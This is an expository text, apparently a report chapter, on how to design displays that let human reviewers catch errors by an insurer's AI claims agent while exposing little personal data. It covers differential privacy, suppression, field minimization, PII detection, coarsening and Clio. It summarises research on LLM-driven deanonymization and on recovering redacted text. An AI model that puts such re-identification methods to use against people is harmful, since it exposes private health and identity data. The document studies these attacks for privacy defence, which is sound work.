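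Anonymity sets shrink when a reader can combine them. Suppose two claims carry the same pseudonym, and the first could belong to any of 40 policyholders and the second to any of 30. Each claim looks safe on its own, but only one person may fit both. Combining totals can similarly reveal one person's data. In another example from the EDPB, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, five of whom form a team with salaries totalling €480,000. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

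*The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) describes the same problem in databases that answer statistical queries. A "tracker" is a series of queries that together reveal the data of a small group or even one person. A database can refuse the query that would complete the series, but only if it keeps track of all the earlier ones. Even then, users can get around the limit by pooling their answers, as could two reviewers who compare notes about their claims.

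Exposure grows with the number of claims a reviewer sees, even when nobody combines information. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 claims a day for 220 days a year, or 13,200 claims, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of concerning someone the reviewer knows. The chance of at least one such claim is 1 − 0.9999^13,200, or about 73%. An insurer therefore has to count each reviewer's total exposure as well as the exposure from each claim. A risk score called KAPR keeps such a running total.

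### Who is reading the display

The same screen exposes different things to different readers. An honest reviewer may recognise a neighbour by accident. *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020), a guide from the UK Anonymisation Network (UKAN), rates this risk as low for researchers, for two reasons. The neighbour's unusual details would have to be on the screen as the researcher browsed past, which is unlikely in a large dataset. And a researcher who then acts on the discovery counts as a deliberate attacker rather than an innocent reader. *Spontaneous recognition* (Ritchie, 2017) goes further and argues that accidental recognition poses no meaningful risk to confidentiality.

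UKAN and Ritchie were both writing about researchers, who study a dataset for its patterns. A claims reviewer reads every file they are given, so UKAN's first reason is much weaker here. Ritchie's argument also matters less if exposure means what a reader can learn, because a neighbour who wanted to keep their depression private has lost something even if the reviewer who recognises them never mentions it. The reviewer may also recognise the wrong person, and Li and colleagues note that a false belief about someone's sensitive attribute can harm them too. The insurer can cheaply make recognition less likely by sending each reviewer claims from another region.

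A curious reviewer looks for a specific person. The low odds of coming across that person's claim by chance then offer no protection, because exposure depends on what the reviewer can search for and open. Logging searches deters this reviewer but does little to limit what an honest reviewer sees without searching.

When a reviewer leaks data, the risk of identification depends on what the recipient knows. An employer or a former partner may recognise the patient from details that mean nothing to the reviewer. The EDPB lists rogue employees, neighbours, journalists and cybercriminals among those who might identify someone, and cautions against assuming that they lack the motivation. Motives change, and identification can happen through negligence. The EDPB also advises against treating a ban in a contract like a ban in law, since the parties may revise or disregard the contract. The contracts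 and access logs that distinguish a display from a published table therefore give less protection against leaks, whereas leaving a field out of the display prevents the reviewer from leaking it.

Someone who steals a reviewer's account can read everything the account can open, whether or not the reviewer would have needed it. If a year's claims remain available, all 13,200 are exposed at once. Hiding the diagnosis behind a button keeps reviewers from seeing it when they don't need it, but doesn't stop someone using a stolen account from opening it.

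*Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) studies the "data snooper", someone who has legitimate access to data but misuses it. The definition includes reviewers who look at data out of curiosity and people who leak it, but explicitly excludes hackers, so an insurer that uses it has to assess the risk from stolen accounts separately.

For leaks and thefts, an insurer can measure exposure directly by having testers act as intruders. The testers gather facts about real people, try to match them to the records, and then check whether the matches are correct. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer mention a test in which gathering information on 100 people took about three person-months. They recommend the method only for new kinds of data whose risk is hard to estimate otherwise, a description that fits agents' traces.

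### Differential privacy

All these measures require a guess about what the reader already knows. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, needs no such guess. It is a property of the random procedure that turns records into output. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set B of possible outputs,

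P(M(x) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ B).

The smaller ε is, the less the output depends on any one record. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A reader can therefore learn very little about that record from the output, whatever else they know.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. If one person can change a count by at most 1, noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε is enough. For ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10.

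### Why it cannot protect the record under review

Suppose the exporter used such a procedure to display the insurance claim. Let c be the claim with the right payment and c′ the same claim with two digits swapped, with all other records unchanged. Whatever rule the reviewer uses to decide, let B be the set of outputs that lead them to stop the payment.

The false-alarm rate is the chance of stopping the correct claim, P(M(c) ∈ B). The catch rate is the chance of stopping the faulty one, P(M(c′) ∈ B). Because c and c′ differ in only one record, the definition of differential privacy applies to them directly:

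catch rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate.

The limit also applies to a reviewer whose rule varies from day to day, because it holds for each rule and therefore for their average. In *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, Wasserman and Zhou (2008) prove the same limit for any statistical test between two possible values of one record.

If ε = 0.1 and the reviewer stops 5% of correct claims, the reviewer catches at most 1.105 × 5%, or about 5.5%, of the errors. A reviewer who ignored the display and stopped 5% of claims at random would catch 5% of the errors, so the display adds at most about half a percentage point. If the error changes two people's records, as a payment to the wrong policyholder might, the definition applies twice, so the factor becomes e^(2ε) and the limit rises only to 6.1%.

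A larger ε allows the reviewer to catch more errors. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a second limit on the share of errors caught, 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-alarm rate), and the lower of the two limits applies. With 5% false alarms, the reviewer can catch at most 13.6% of errors when ε is 1, 36.9% when it is 2 and 95.3% when it is 3. Catching 95% requires an ε of at least 2.94, at which point the guarantee no longer prevents a curious reader from telling two possible diagnoses apart with the same accuracy.

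The conflict arises because differential privacy protects every fact in a record equally, and the error is one of those facts. An exporter could instead add noise only to the diagnosis and show the exact amounts. The limit would then stop applying to swapped digits but would still apply to any error that only the diagnosis reveals, such as payment for a treatment the policy excludes.

Differential privacy suits dashboards that show totals over many cases. Suppose an automatic comparison normally finds that payment and invoice differ in 100 of the 10,000 claims handled each week, and the number jumps to 300 after a software update. Noise with an average size of 10 will not hide that jump. The insurer can see from the dashboard that something is wrong with the agent, but a reviewer has to open individual claims, on a display without such noise, to find out what.

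The protection weakens as the insurer publishes more figures from the same claims, because the figures' ε values add up. Ten totals, each at ε = 0.1, give a combined ε of 1. The ε values for weekly totals don't add up if each week covers different people, but they do for someone who claims every week.

### Plotting errors caught against exposure

Duncan and colleagues' R-U confidentiality map can be used to compare displays that differ in both disclosure risk (R) and usefulness, or data utility (U). It plots each way of releasing data as a point, with risk on the vertical axis and utility on the horizontal axis. Changing a setting, such as the amount of noise, traces a curve.

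The first example in Duncan and colleagues' paper uses an American housing survey of 64,998 records. In an earlier experiment, researchers had added noise to the data and then tried to re-identify 771 unusual records. Duncan and colleagues defined risk as the share of these records that could be matched correctly, and usefulness as how precisely an analyst could estimate an average. At the second-highest noise level, usefulness was 0.81, where 1 is the usefulness of the data without noise. At the highest level, usefulness fell to 0.10, while risk dropped only slightly. They concluded that noise much above the second-highest level had little value.

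Precision in estimating an average doesn't help someone judge a single claim. Duncan and colleagues say both measures should fit the situation, so for an oversight display, usefulness can be redefined as the share of errors that reviewers catch. The false-alarm rate must be reported with it, because a reviewer could catch every error by stopping every payment.

The invented claim gives four points on such a map. Each display in the table adds to the one above it.

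| Display | Errors a reviewer could catch | Data added |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and policy limit | none of the three | the proposed amount |
| Plus invoice and payee check | swapped digits, wrong payee | the invoiced amount and whether the accounts match |
| Plus diagnosis and policy terms | all three | a sensitive attribute |
| Plus the rest of the file | all three | name, birth date, postcode and account number |

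The last display lies directly above the third on the map because it exposes more data without helping reviewers catch more errors. The insurer can reject it, unless one of the added fields reveals an error that nobody had listed. The map alone doesn't determine whether the second or third display is better, so the insurer has to decide how many mistaken payments for excluded treatments would justify showing reviewers the diagnosis.

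The table lists only what a perfectly attentive reviewer could catch. To place the points properly, the insurer has to plant errors in test claims and count how many the reviewers catch. The resulting curve may differ from a statistician's. Less masking should not make the data less useful to an analyst, who can ignore an irrelevant column, but an extra field may distract or mislead a reviewer, as news of a confession did the fingerprint examiners. So beyond some point, showing more could increase exposure and reduce the number of errors caught.

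A display's position on the exposure axis depends on who is reading it. Duncan and colleagues advise protecting against the worst of several possible snoopers. For an insurer, the worst may be an account thief, who can take an amount of data that depends more on what the account can open than on what each screen shows by default. A map drawn only for that thief could make the second and fourth displays look equally risky, although an honest reviewer would learn far less from the second. The insurer would do better to draw a separate map for each kind of reader.

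## Removing data by suppression and field minimization

The simplest way to reduce exposure is to leave data out of the display. An insurer can use suppression, which withholds values that look risky, such as the policyholder's name, and shows the rest of the record. Alternatively, it can use field minimization, which shows only the fields needed for the review decision.

The difference matters most for data that nobody planned for. Suppose a software update adds the policyholder's employer to every claim record. Under suppression, the display shows the employer until someone adds it to the list of things to hide, while field minimization keeps it off the screen until someone makes a case for showing it. If nobody considers the new field, suppression exposes the data, and field minimization may hide an error from reviewers.

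### Blanks that a reader can fill in

Hiding a single figure in a table often fails because readers can work it out from the totals. The invented table below counts an insurer's claims. Only one person in Berlin claimed for depression, so the insurer wants to hide that figure before publishing the table.

| Diagnosis | Berlin | Hamburg | Munich | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 12 | 9 | 15 | 36 |
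| Depression | 1 | 14 | 11 | 26 |
| Fracture | 20 | 17 | 8 | 45 |
| Total | 33 | 40 | 34 | 107 |

As Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer explain, statistical offices first use a sensitivity rule to find and hide risky cells, which is called primary suppression. Under the p% rule for tables of amounts, for example, a total is sensitive if one contributor could use it to estimate another's amount to within p per cent. The offices then hide more cells so that readers can't recover the first ones from the totals. This is called secondary or complementary suppression.

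If the insurer hides only the 1, a reader can calculate 26 − 14 − 11 = 1. Hiding Hamburg's 14 as well prevents this calculation, but the Berlin column still gives 33 − 12 − 20 = 1. The insurer also has to hide the asthma figures for both cities, because hiding only one would let the reader recover it from its row. With all four cells hidden, including three harmless ones, the reader can tell only that Berlin had between 0 and 13 depression claims.

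The same arithmetic can reveal a hidden item in a single claim. Suppose the €1,240 invoice lists three items. The display shows the total and two items, €140 and €300, but hides the third because its price would give away the treatment. The hidden item must cost €1,240 − €140 − €300 = €800, and anyone who has the clinic's price list can look up what costs €800.

A display that shows a total must therefore hide either none of its parts or at least two. Even two may not be enough. If the exporter hides the €140 and €800 items, the reader knows that they add up to €940, and a reader who recognises €140 as the usual consultation fee can again work out the rest. It is safer to calculate the range of values a hidden figure could still take, given everything on the screen and what the reader probably knows, and to hide more if that range is narrow. Totals can also be less obvious. For example, a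 display that shows the policy limit of €2,000 and the €580 of cover that will remain reveals the proposed payment of €1,420. In this claim, the exporter can hide all the items, because a reviewer looking for swapped digits needs the invoice total but none of the items.

A blank can reveal information even without a total. Suppose the exporter hides only stigmatized diagnoses. Out of 1,000 claims, it hides the diagnosis in 40, including all 30 cases of depression. A reader who sees a blank can then raise their estimate of the chance of depression from 3% to 75%. To prevent this, the exporter has to make a blank equally likely for every diagnosis, for instance by hiding all of them. It could also show the diagnosis only when the invoice and payment amounts match, as suggested earlier. A blank then reveals only that the amounts differ, which is already visible, as long as the agent's mistakes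 with amounts are unrelated to the diagnosis.

### Choosing the fields

An insurer can carry out field minimization as an algorithm:

1. List the types of error that reviewers have to catch.
2. For each field, and each automatic check on hidden fields, mark the errors it reveals.
3. Give each field or check a price that reflects how much it exposes.
4. Choose the cheapest set that reveals every error on the list.

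The last step is the weighted set cover problem. Let E be the set of errors, and let option j have weight w_j and reveal the errors S_j. The task is to find the set of options with the lowest total weight that together reveal every error in E.

The following table applies this to the invented claim, with made-up prices. The screen always shows the proposed payment because the reviewer has to approve it.

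| Option | Errors it reveals | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice total | swapped digits | 1 |
| Check of the payee's account against the one on file | wrong payee | 1 |
| Both account numbers | wrong payee | 6 |
| Diagnosis and policy terms | excluded treatment | 8 |
| Scanned invoice and policy terms | swapped digits, excluded treatment | 15 |
| Complete file | all three | 25 |

A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the option with the least exposure per error not yet covered. It first takes the invoice total and the account check, which have an exposure of 1 per error, compared with 7.5 for the scanned invoice and about 8.3 for the complete file. The only error left is the excluded treatment. The diagnosis reveals it with an exposure of 8, compared with 15 for the scanned invoice and 25 for the complete file, so the algorithm adds the diagnosis and stops at a total exposure of 10.

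This set has the lowest total exposure, but a greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best set. Suppose the exporter could also produce an extract with the invoice total, the treatment and the policy terms, at an exposure of 8.5. The algorithm would still choose the invoice total at 1 and later the diagnosis at 8, for a combined exposure of 9 to cover the same two errors. In general, the exposure of its result is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the lowest possible, where n is the number of errors. That factor is 1.83 for three errors and about 3.6 for twenty. With six options, a computer can try all 64 combinations. Even 20 options give only about a million, so an insurer needs the greedy algorithm only for much larger records.

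Assigning an exposure score to each field is harder than running the algorithm. Adding the scores assumes that each field exposes the same amount whatever else is on the screen, which is false for quasi-identifiers, because they identify people in combination. Where the options include several quasi-identifiers, the insurer should score whole displays, for instance by the size of the anonymity set each one leaves. The exact scores matter less in this example, because the scanned invoice contains the diagnosis and so must expose at least as much.

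The algorithm also shows how many points it takes to catch each error. Excluded treatments account for 8 of the 10 points, so a check that used fewer points would help most there.

People should decide which fields reveal which errors, because language models are not yet reliable at this. *PII-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could identify the personal data that a question requires. Even advanced models struggled, particularly when a text involved several people, as a claim does when the agent has confused two policyholders.

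### Errors that nobody listed

The main objection to field minimization, as to any selective display, is that it covers only the errors somebody has listed. A birth date would distinguish a father and son with the same name, but it reveals none of the errors in the table above, so the algorithm leaves it out.

The random sample of complete files suggested earlier would make up for this better when the error is more common. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a week and an unlisted error affects one in 1,000, or ten a week. If reviewers see the complete file for 1% of claims, a faulty one will enter the sample about every ten weeks. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study noticed only about half of the wrong answers they were shown. At that rate, the insurer would discover the error after about 20 weeks and 200 faulty claims. A 5% sample would cut the delay to about four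 weeks.

Sampling adds little exposure. With the exposure values above, a 1% sample raises the average exposure per claim from 10 to 10.15, and a 5% sample raises it to 10.75. The larger drawback is probably the time it takes reviewers.

Sampling works only for errors that are fairly common. An error that affects one claim in a million would take roughly 190 years to appear in the 1% sample. If such an error could be very expensive, the insurer has to find it another way, such as by showing more of the file for every large payment.

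### Finding personal data in free text

Choosing which fields to export works only if each fact has its own field. A policyholder's e-mail may mention an amount, an illness and a daughter's name in one sentence, so the exporter has to find the personal data before removing it.

Pattern matching looks for text with a fixed shape. A regular expression, a formula for such a shape, can describe an e-mail address or an international bank account number (IBAN). For ambiguous strings of digits, the program can also look for nearby words such as "account". The method can't recognise names it hasn't been given, because names have no fixed shape.

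A trained detector also uses the surrounding words. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the model that reportedly screens Project Lily's conversations. Privacy Filter splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates how likely each of 33 labels is for each token. One label means that the token is not personal data. The other 32 mark a token as the beginning, middle, end or whole of an item in one of eight categories. A further step picks the best sequence of labels for the whole text, so that the labels can't mark a name as ending before it begins. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less text.

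*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared redaction methods on 100 documents containing 900 personal values. Regular expressions, combined with a search for the subject's known name, found 800 but missed all 100 names of people the subject had given as references. An insurer would face the same problem with an e-mail that names a policyholder's daughter, because it knows the policyholder's name but not the daughter's. Three designs that used a trained model found all 900 values.

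Results on other texts were worse. *Hardening x402* (2026) tested detectors on the descriptions and web addresses attached to agents' payments. Regular expressions found nearly all the e-mail addresses and IBANs but no names, while a trained detector found 55% of the names. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model missed 22.3% of the names in unfamiliar text.

Privacy Filter's miss rate also depends on the text. The table combines tests by de Bourcy and colleagues with an outside evaluation from Uppala's *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026).

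| Text | Personal data missed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| General synthetic benchmark | 2.0% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions | 20.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Short statements that first say what the value is | 13.7% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Values with no such clue | 41.6% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Customer-support text in English | 15.9% | Uppala |
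| Financial documents in English | 51.0% | Uppala |

The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Uppala counted a value as found only if the model marked exactly the right characters. In the financial documents, the model was good at recognising account numbers but missed details in running text, such as employers' names. After de Bourcy and colleagues trained the model further on a tenth of the available medical and legal examples, it missed only 4% of the personal data in that kind of text.

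Part of the variation comes from the tests. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, was one of the designs that found all 900 values in *Redacting Personal Data*. In *REDACT* (2026), it found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, point out that test datasets define personal data differently. For example, they differ on whether to include the last four digits of a card number. *RedactionBench* (2026) adds that existing tests don't resemble real documents.

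Published scores may therefore be too optimistic. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) lists ten detection systems, nine of which reportedly find about 95% or more of personal data. However, *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* (Chen, 2025) cites a study in which automated tools found only 67% in real clinical use. An insurer should measure the miss rate on its own e-mails.

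Even a low miss rate adds up. If an e-mail contains ten identifying details and the detector misses each with a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With a miss rate of 20%, it is 89%. Chen cites research showing that redaction tools make more errors with names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people.

Detectors can also hide too much. In Uppala's test on medical questions, only 32% of the passages that Privacy Filter marked were marked correctly. That figure understates the filter's precision, because the dataset counts only data about the person asking the question, so correctly masking a relative's name counts as a mistake. But de Bourcy and colleagues themselves warn that excess redaction can remove context that a reviewer needs. If the detector masks the treatment date in the insurance claim, the reviewer can't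 tell whether the policy was in force.

De Bourcy and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved where the data are very sensitive. But anyone who checks a redacted e-mail against the original sees everything the redaction was meant to hide. Checking only a sample would limit that exposure.

### Working out what the redaction hid

A detector that finds every name can still leave enough context for a reader to guess what was removed. If the exporter masks "diabetes" in an e-mail but leaves a sentence about insulin injections, the reviewer can fill in the blank. Chen describes RedactBuster, a program that inferred with 98.5% accuracy what type of information a redaction had removed. That does little harm if the exporter already labels each blank with its type, but other programs try to recover the content itself.

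*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes one such method, which searches for background passages related to the document and gives them to a language model along with the text around a blank. The model fills the blanks one at a time. An insurer could use a similar attack to test its own redaction. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026), the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reconstruct what another model had removed and measured the share of hidden tokens it recovered.

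Language models can also identify the person behind a text that contains no names. Two studies used interviews that Anthropic had published, with identifying information removed, of 1,250 professionals discussing their work with AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li took 24 interviews that mentioned specific research projects and identified 6 of the speakers by matching the projects to publications. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists.

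These people were unusually identifiable. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). To measure success more reliably, the study generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. Models with web search correctly identified the person in up to 48.3% of these interviews. Some models identified 15% to 28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

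Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified. Masking names and similar items with Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters. It lowered the models' average accuracy only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. Ordinary wording, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time, revealed who the speakers were. When a model trained on earlier attacks chose which passages to remove, it removed 2.64% of the characters, and accuracy fell to 35.1%.

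Most policyholders have less information about themselves online than the people in this test, so the rates for insurance claims would probably be lower. But a curious reviewer no longer needs much skill or patience, because a chatbot with web search can do the searching. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced their average accuracy to 21.6%, but an insurer doesn't control the instructions given to a chatbot on a reviewer's own phone.

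Rewriting the text protects people better than masking names. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested this on 53 of the Anthropic interviews whose speakers a model could identify. After Presidio had masked the interviews, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 speakers. The researchers' own program, AURA, looks for details that could help a web search, masks them, and writes several possible replacements. It then keeps the version from which another model can infer the least. After AURA had rewritten the interviews, the same models identified between 0 and 7 speakers.

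The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted an analyst to be able to recover. That may be enough for a study of attitudes to AI, but a claims reviewer could need a detail that was lost. Rewriting also changes the evidence. If a policyholder's e-mail gives 3 May as the date of treatment and the rewritten version says "in spring", the reviewer can't check whether the agent copied the date correctly. Wen and Li tested replacing true details with false ones, which reduced the models' accuracy to 34.2%, but a reviewer would then be judging the agent against invented facts.

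### When redaction costs little

Redaction does little harm to a review when the evidence lies elsewhere in the text. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how to tell which of several agents wrote each passage of a joint text. Each agent's choice of words follows a slight statistical bias set by its own secret key, so a program with the keys can identify the author. Replacing names, e-mail addresses and similar data with placeholders hardly changed the program's accuracy, because the bias runs through the whole text. Accuracy dropped slightly in only two of the nine arrangements of four to six agents that the researchers tested.

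Removing the agents' names did far more damage in another of their tests, in which a language model read logs without these hidden signals and had to identify which agent had caused a failure. The model was right in 35% to 54% of cases with the names, depending on the method, and in at most 4% without them. Zhu and Pu found a similar effect when they removed the names of software components. To avoid this, an exporter can mask customers' names and keep agents' names, provided that its detector doesn't mistake an agent with a human name for a customer.

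## Coarsening data into ranges, blurs and summaries

Unlike suppression, coarsening leaves the reviewer some evidence, because a coarsened value is less precise than the original but still true. The table shows the usual forms.

| Form | Exact value | Coarsened value |
|---|---|---|
| Range | €1,240 | €1,000 to under €1,500 |
| Rounding | €1,240 | about €1,200 |
| Top-coding, one open-ended band for all high values | €61,300 | €5,000 or more |
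| Broader category | depression | mental illness |
| Shorter date | 3 May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Shorter postcode | 10437 | 1043* |

Rounding is a range under another name, since "about €1,200" covers everything from €1,150 to just under €1,250.

### Why noise misleads a reviewer

Adding noise, the usual way to achieve differential privacy, also hides exact values, but it replaces them with false ones that look precise. Statisticians can accept this because the changes largely cancel out over many records. For example, the office that ran Britain's 1971 census randomly added 1 to some counts and subtracted 1 from others. The changes don't cancel out for a reviewer who is judging a single claim.

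Suppose the exporter changes the invoice and the payment separately, each by a random amount of up to €200 in either direction. A correct claim might show an invoice of €1,110 and a payment of €1,390. To stop no more than 5% of correct claims, the reviewer has to ignore apparent overpayments below about €274. The reviewer will then catch a real overpayment of €180 only 29% of the time.

With this noise, a reader can still tell that the true amount lies within a €400 window. Bands €400 wide disclose just as much but would reveal the overpayment 45% of the time, with no false alarms. Noise can also cause new errors, because a reviewer who corrects the payment by copying the displayed invoice amount enters a wrong figure.

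### What a range costs

Suppose the display shows both amounts in bands of width w, and the amounts differ by e. The reviewer can see the error only if the amounts fall into different bands. Let u be the distance from the lower amount down to the bottom of its band. The higher amount falls into another band if u + e ≥ w, or u ≥ w − e. If the exporter places the bands at random, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and w, so

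P(error visible) = e/w if e < w, and 1 if e ≥ w.

The €180 error is therefore visible 36% of the time in €500 bands and always in €100 bands. Correct payments never cause a false alarm, because equal amounts always share a band.

Most sets of bands start at zero, which fixes their edges, so chance doesn't determine whether the error in a single claim is visible. With €500 bands, €1,240 and €1,420 both appear as "€1,000 to €1,500", and the reviewer can't see the error. If the exporter instead rounds to the nearest €500, the reviewer sees about €1,000 and about €1,500. The bands are just as wide, but one edge now lies at €1,250, between the two amounts. Over many claims, the formula still gives the share of errors that are visible, provided the amounts are spread fairly evenly within the bands.

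An exporter that places the bands at random should keep the same edges each time someone opens the claim. Otherwise a reader can open it repeatedly and narrow down the value from where the bands overlap. For bands of width w, the overlap after n openings averages 2w/(n + 1), so nine openings narrow a €500 band to an average of €100.

Narrower bands reveal smaller errors but expose more. Suppose a bookkeeper at the clinic knows that it sent 600 invoices, spread evenly between €0 and €3,000, or one for every €5. The next table compares four band widths. The €36 error would result if the agent swapped the last two digits of €1,240 and paid €1,204.

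| Band width | €180 error visible | €36 error visible | Invoices in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 36% | 7% | 100 |
| €200 | 90% | 18% | 40 |
| €100 | 100% | 36% | 20 |
| €50 | 100% | 72% | 10 |

As long as the error is smaller than the band, halving the band's width doubles the chance of seeing the error and halves the anonymity set. Swapping two neighbouring digits can change a whole-euro amount by as little as €9. The insurer would need €9 bands to guarantee that every such swap is visible, and those would leave the bookkeeper with about two invoices to choose from. Ranges work better when small errors don't matter. An insurer that cares only about overpayments of €200 or more can use €200 bands and still see every one of them.

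### Where to put the edges

Band edges should sit at the values where the right decision changes. The policy in the claim pays up to €2,000. A band from €1,750 to €2,250 would make an allowed payment of €1,900 look the same as a forbidden one of €2,100. Two bands, one for payments up to and including €2,000 and one for anything higher, are enough for the reviewer to apply the limit correctly.

The same rule applies to dates and categories. A date shown as "May 2026" lets a reviewer check that the policy was in force if cover began on 1 May, but not if it began on 2 May. The category "surgery" would merge a covered hip operation with an excluded cosmetic one, so the categories have to follow the policy's exclusions. The exporter has to assign the categories because the agent may have misread the treatment.

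An edge at the policy limit doesn't help reviewers catch errors that stay on one side of it, such as the swapped digits. An edge can also expose data. Thousands of policyholders may share a €2,000 limit, but if the exporter places an edge at the amount of cover one person has left, that edge reveals how much the person has already claimed.

Top-coding leaves the largest gap, because the top band has no upper end and can hide an error of any size from the reviewer. If the agent pays €60,000 on a €6,000 invoice, both amounts appear as "€5,000 or more". Statistical offices use top-coding because the few people with very high values are easy to identify. But mistakes cost most in high-value claims, so an insurer should show those amounts exactly, or in bands with an upper end, and accept the extra exposure.

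### Blurred video and images

Experiments with blurred pictures show how well people can judge coarsened evidence. Behavioural researchers sometimes pay online workers to mark events in videos, which lets strangers see the participants' faces. In *Glance Privacy*, Gordon, Lasecki and colleagues (2014) had workers watch 30-second segments from a video of two people on a date and mark each time one of them nodded. The researchers used a clear version and a blurred one. Afterwards, without warning, they asked the workers to pick out the person from six photographs of similar-looking people.

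Of the 43 workers who saw the clear video, 29 (67%) identified the person. Only 6 of the 35 who saw the blurred video (17%) did so, about the rate expected from picking a photograph at random. Precision (the share of marked nods that were real) hardly changed, at 94.2% with the clear video and 93.9% with the blurred one.

Precision doesn't show how many nods the workers missed. The paper reports recall, the share of real nods that workers marked, as below 2% for both versions, which is so low that it may be a misprint. That leaves a gap in the evidence for oversight displays, where the equivalent of recall is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

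Lasecki and colleagues followed this pilot with a larger study in 2015, *Exploring Privacy and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Crowdsourced Behavioral Video Coding*. According to a summary by Sukrit V (2017), as blur increased, workers' ability to identify people fell faster than their F1 score, which does take missed events into account. Workers told about the line-up in advance were no better at identifying people. To judge smiles, workers needed an unblurred window over the mouth. The researchers also built a tool, Incognito, that lets others test how much they can blur their own videos before accuracy suffers.

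These line-ups tested whether workers could recognise a stranger's face. A reviewer who already knows the person has more information to work from, and Gordon and colleagues note that clothing, voice and surroundings can also reveal who someone is.

Research on blurring images for content moderators provides evidence on accuracy but not on privacy. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) proposed blurring disturbing images just enough that moderators could still judge them. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, compared six designs with online workers. One showed clear images, two used a fixed blur, and three let workers reduce the blur by clicking, hovering or moving a slider. Adjustable blurring could reduce the emotional impact on workers without making them slower or less accurate. Das and colleagues wanted to protect moderators, so they measured the workers' well-being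 and not what the workers learned about the people in the pictures.

Blurring worked in the video studies because a nod moves the whole head, while recognising a face depends on finer detail. On a scanned invoice, the amount and the patient's name are printed at about the same size, so a blur strong enough to hide the name would also hide the swapped digits. The exporter would have to blur only the name.

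### How Clio summarises conversations

A machine-written summary coarsens a conversation, since many different conversations could be summarized as "the user asks for help with a job application". Unlike a range, a summary can be false, and no fixed rule determines what it leaves out.

Anthropic uses summaries to study large numbers of conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system's main steps:

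1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to omit private information.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm called k-means groups similar answers.
3. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A more capable language model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again omitting private information.
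5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues used an automated check to test the privacy of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final descriptions failed the check. A display for a single claim could achieve only the first reduction, because the later steps combine many people's conversations. The check rated how identifiable people were, so a summary that gives a diagnosis but no identifying details could pass.

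Staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failures were summaries that left out some of the user's requests in long conversations about several subjects. In another test, Clio sorted 19,476 synthetic conversations into 20 known topics with 94% accuracy. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful topics.

Clio can reveal problems that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. The company needs more detail to act against particular accounts, so in safety investigations it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, links the results to accounts, and restricts access to a small number of staff. Tamkin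 and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. An insurer could use such a system to notice that an agent often misreads one clinic's invoices, but not to decide whether to pay a particular claim.

### Clio in 2026

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations but received only descriptions and counts.

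Privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, on a local copy of Clio, that such layered protections can still leak a person's medical history. The paper argues that only formal guarantees, which a system called Urania offers, would be enough.

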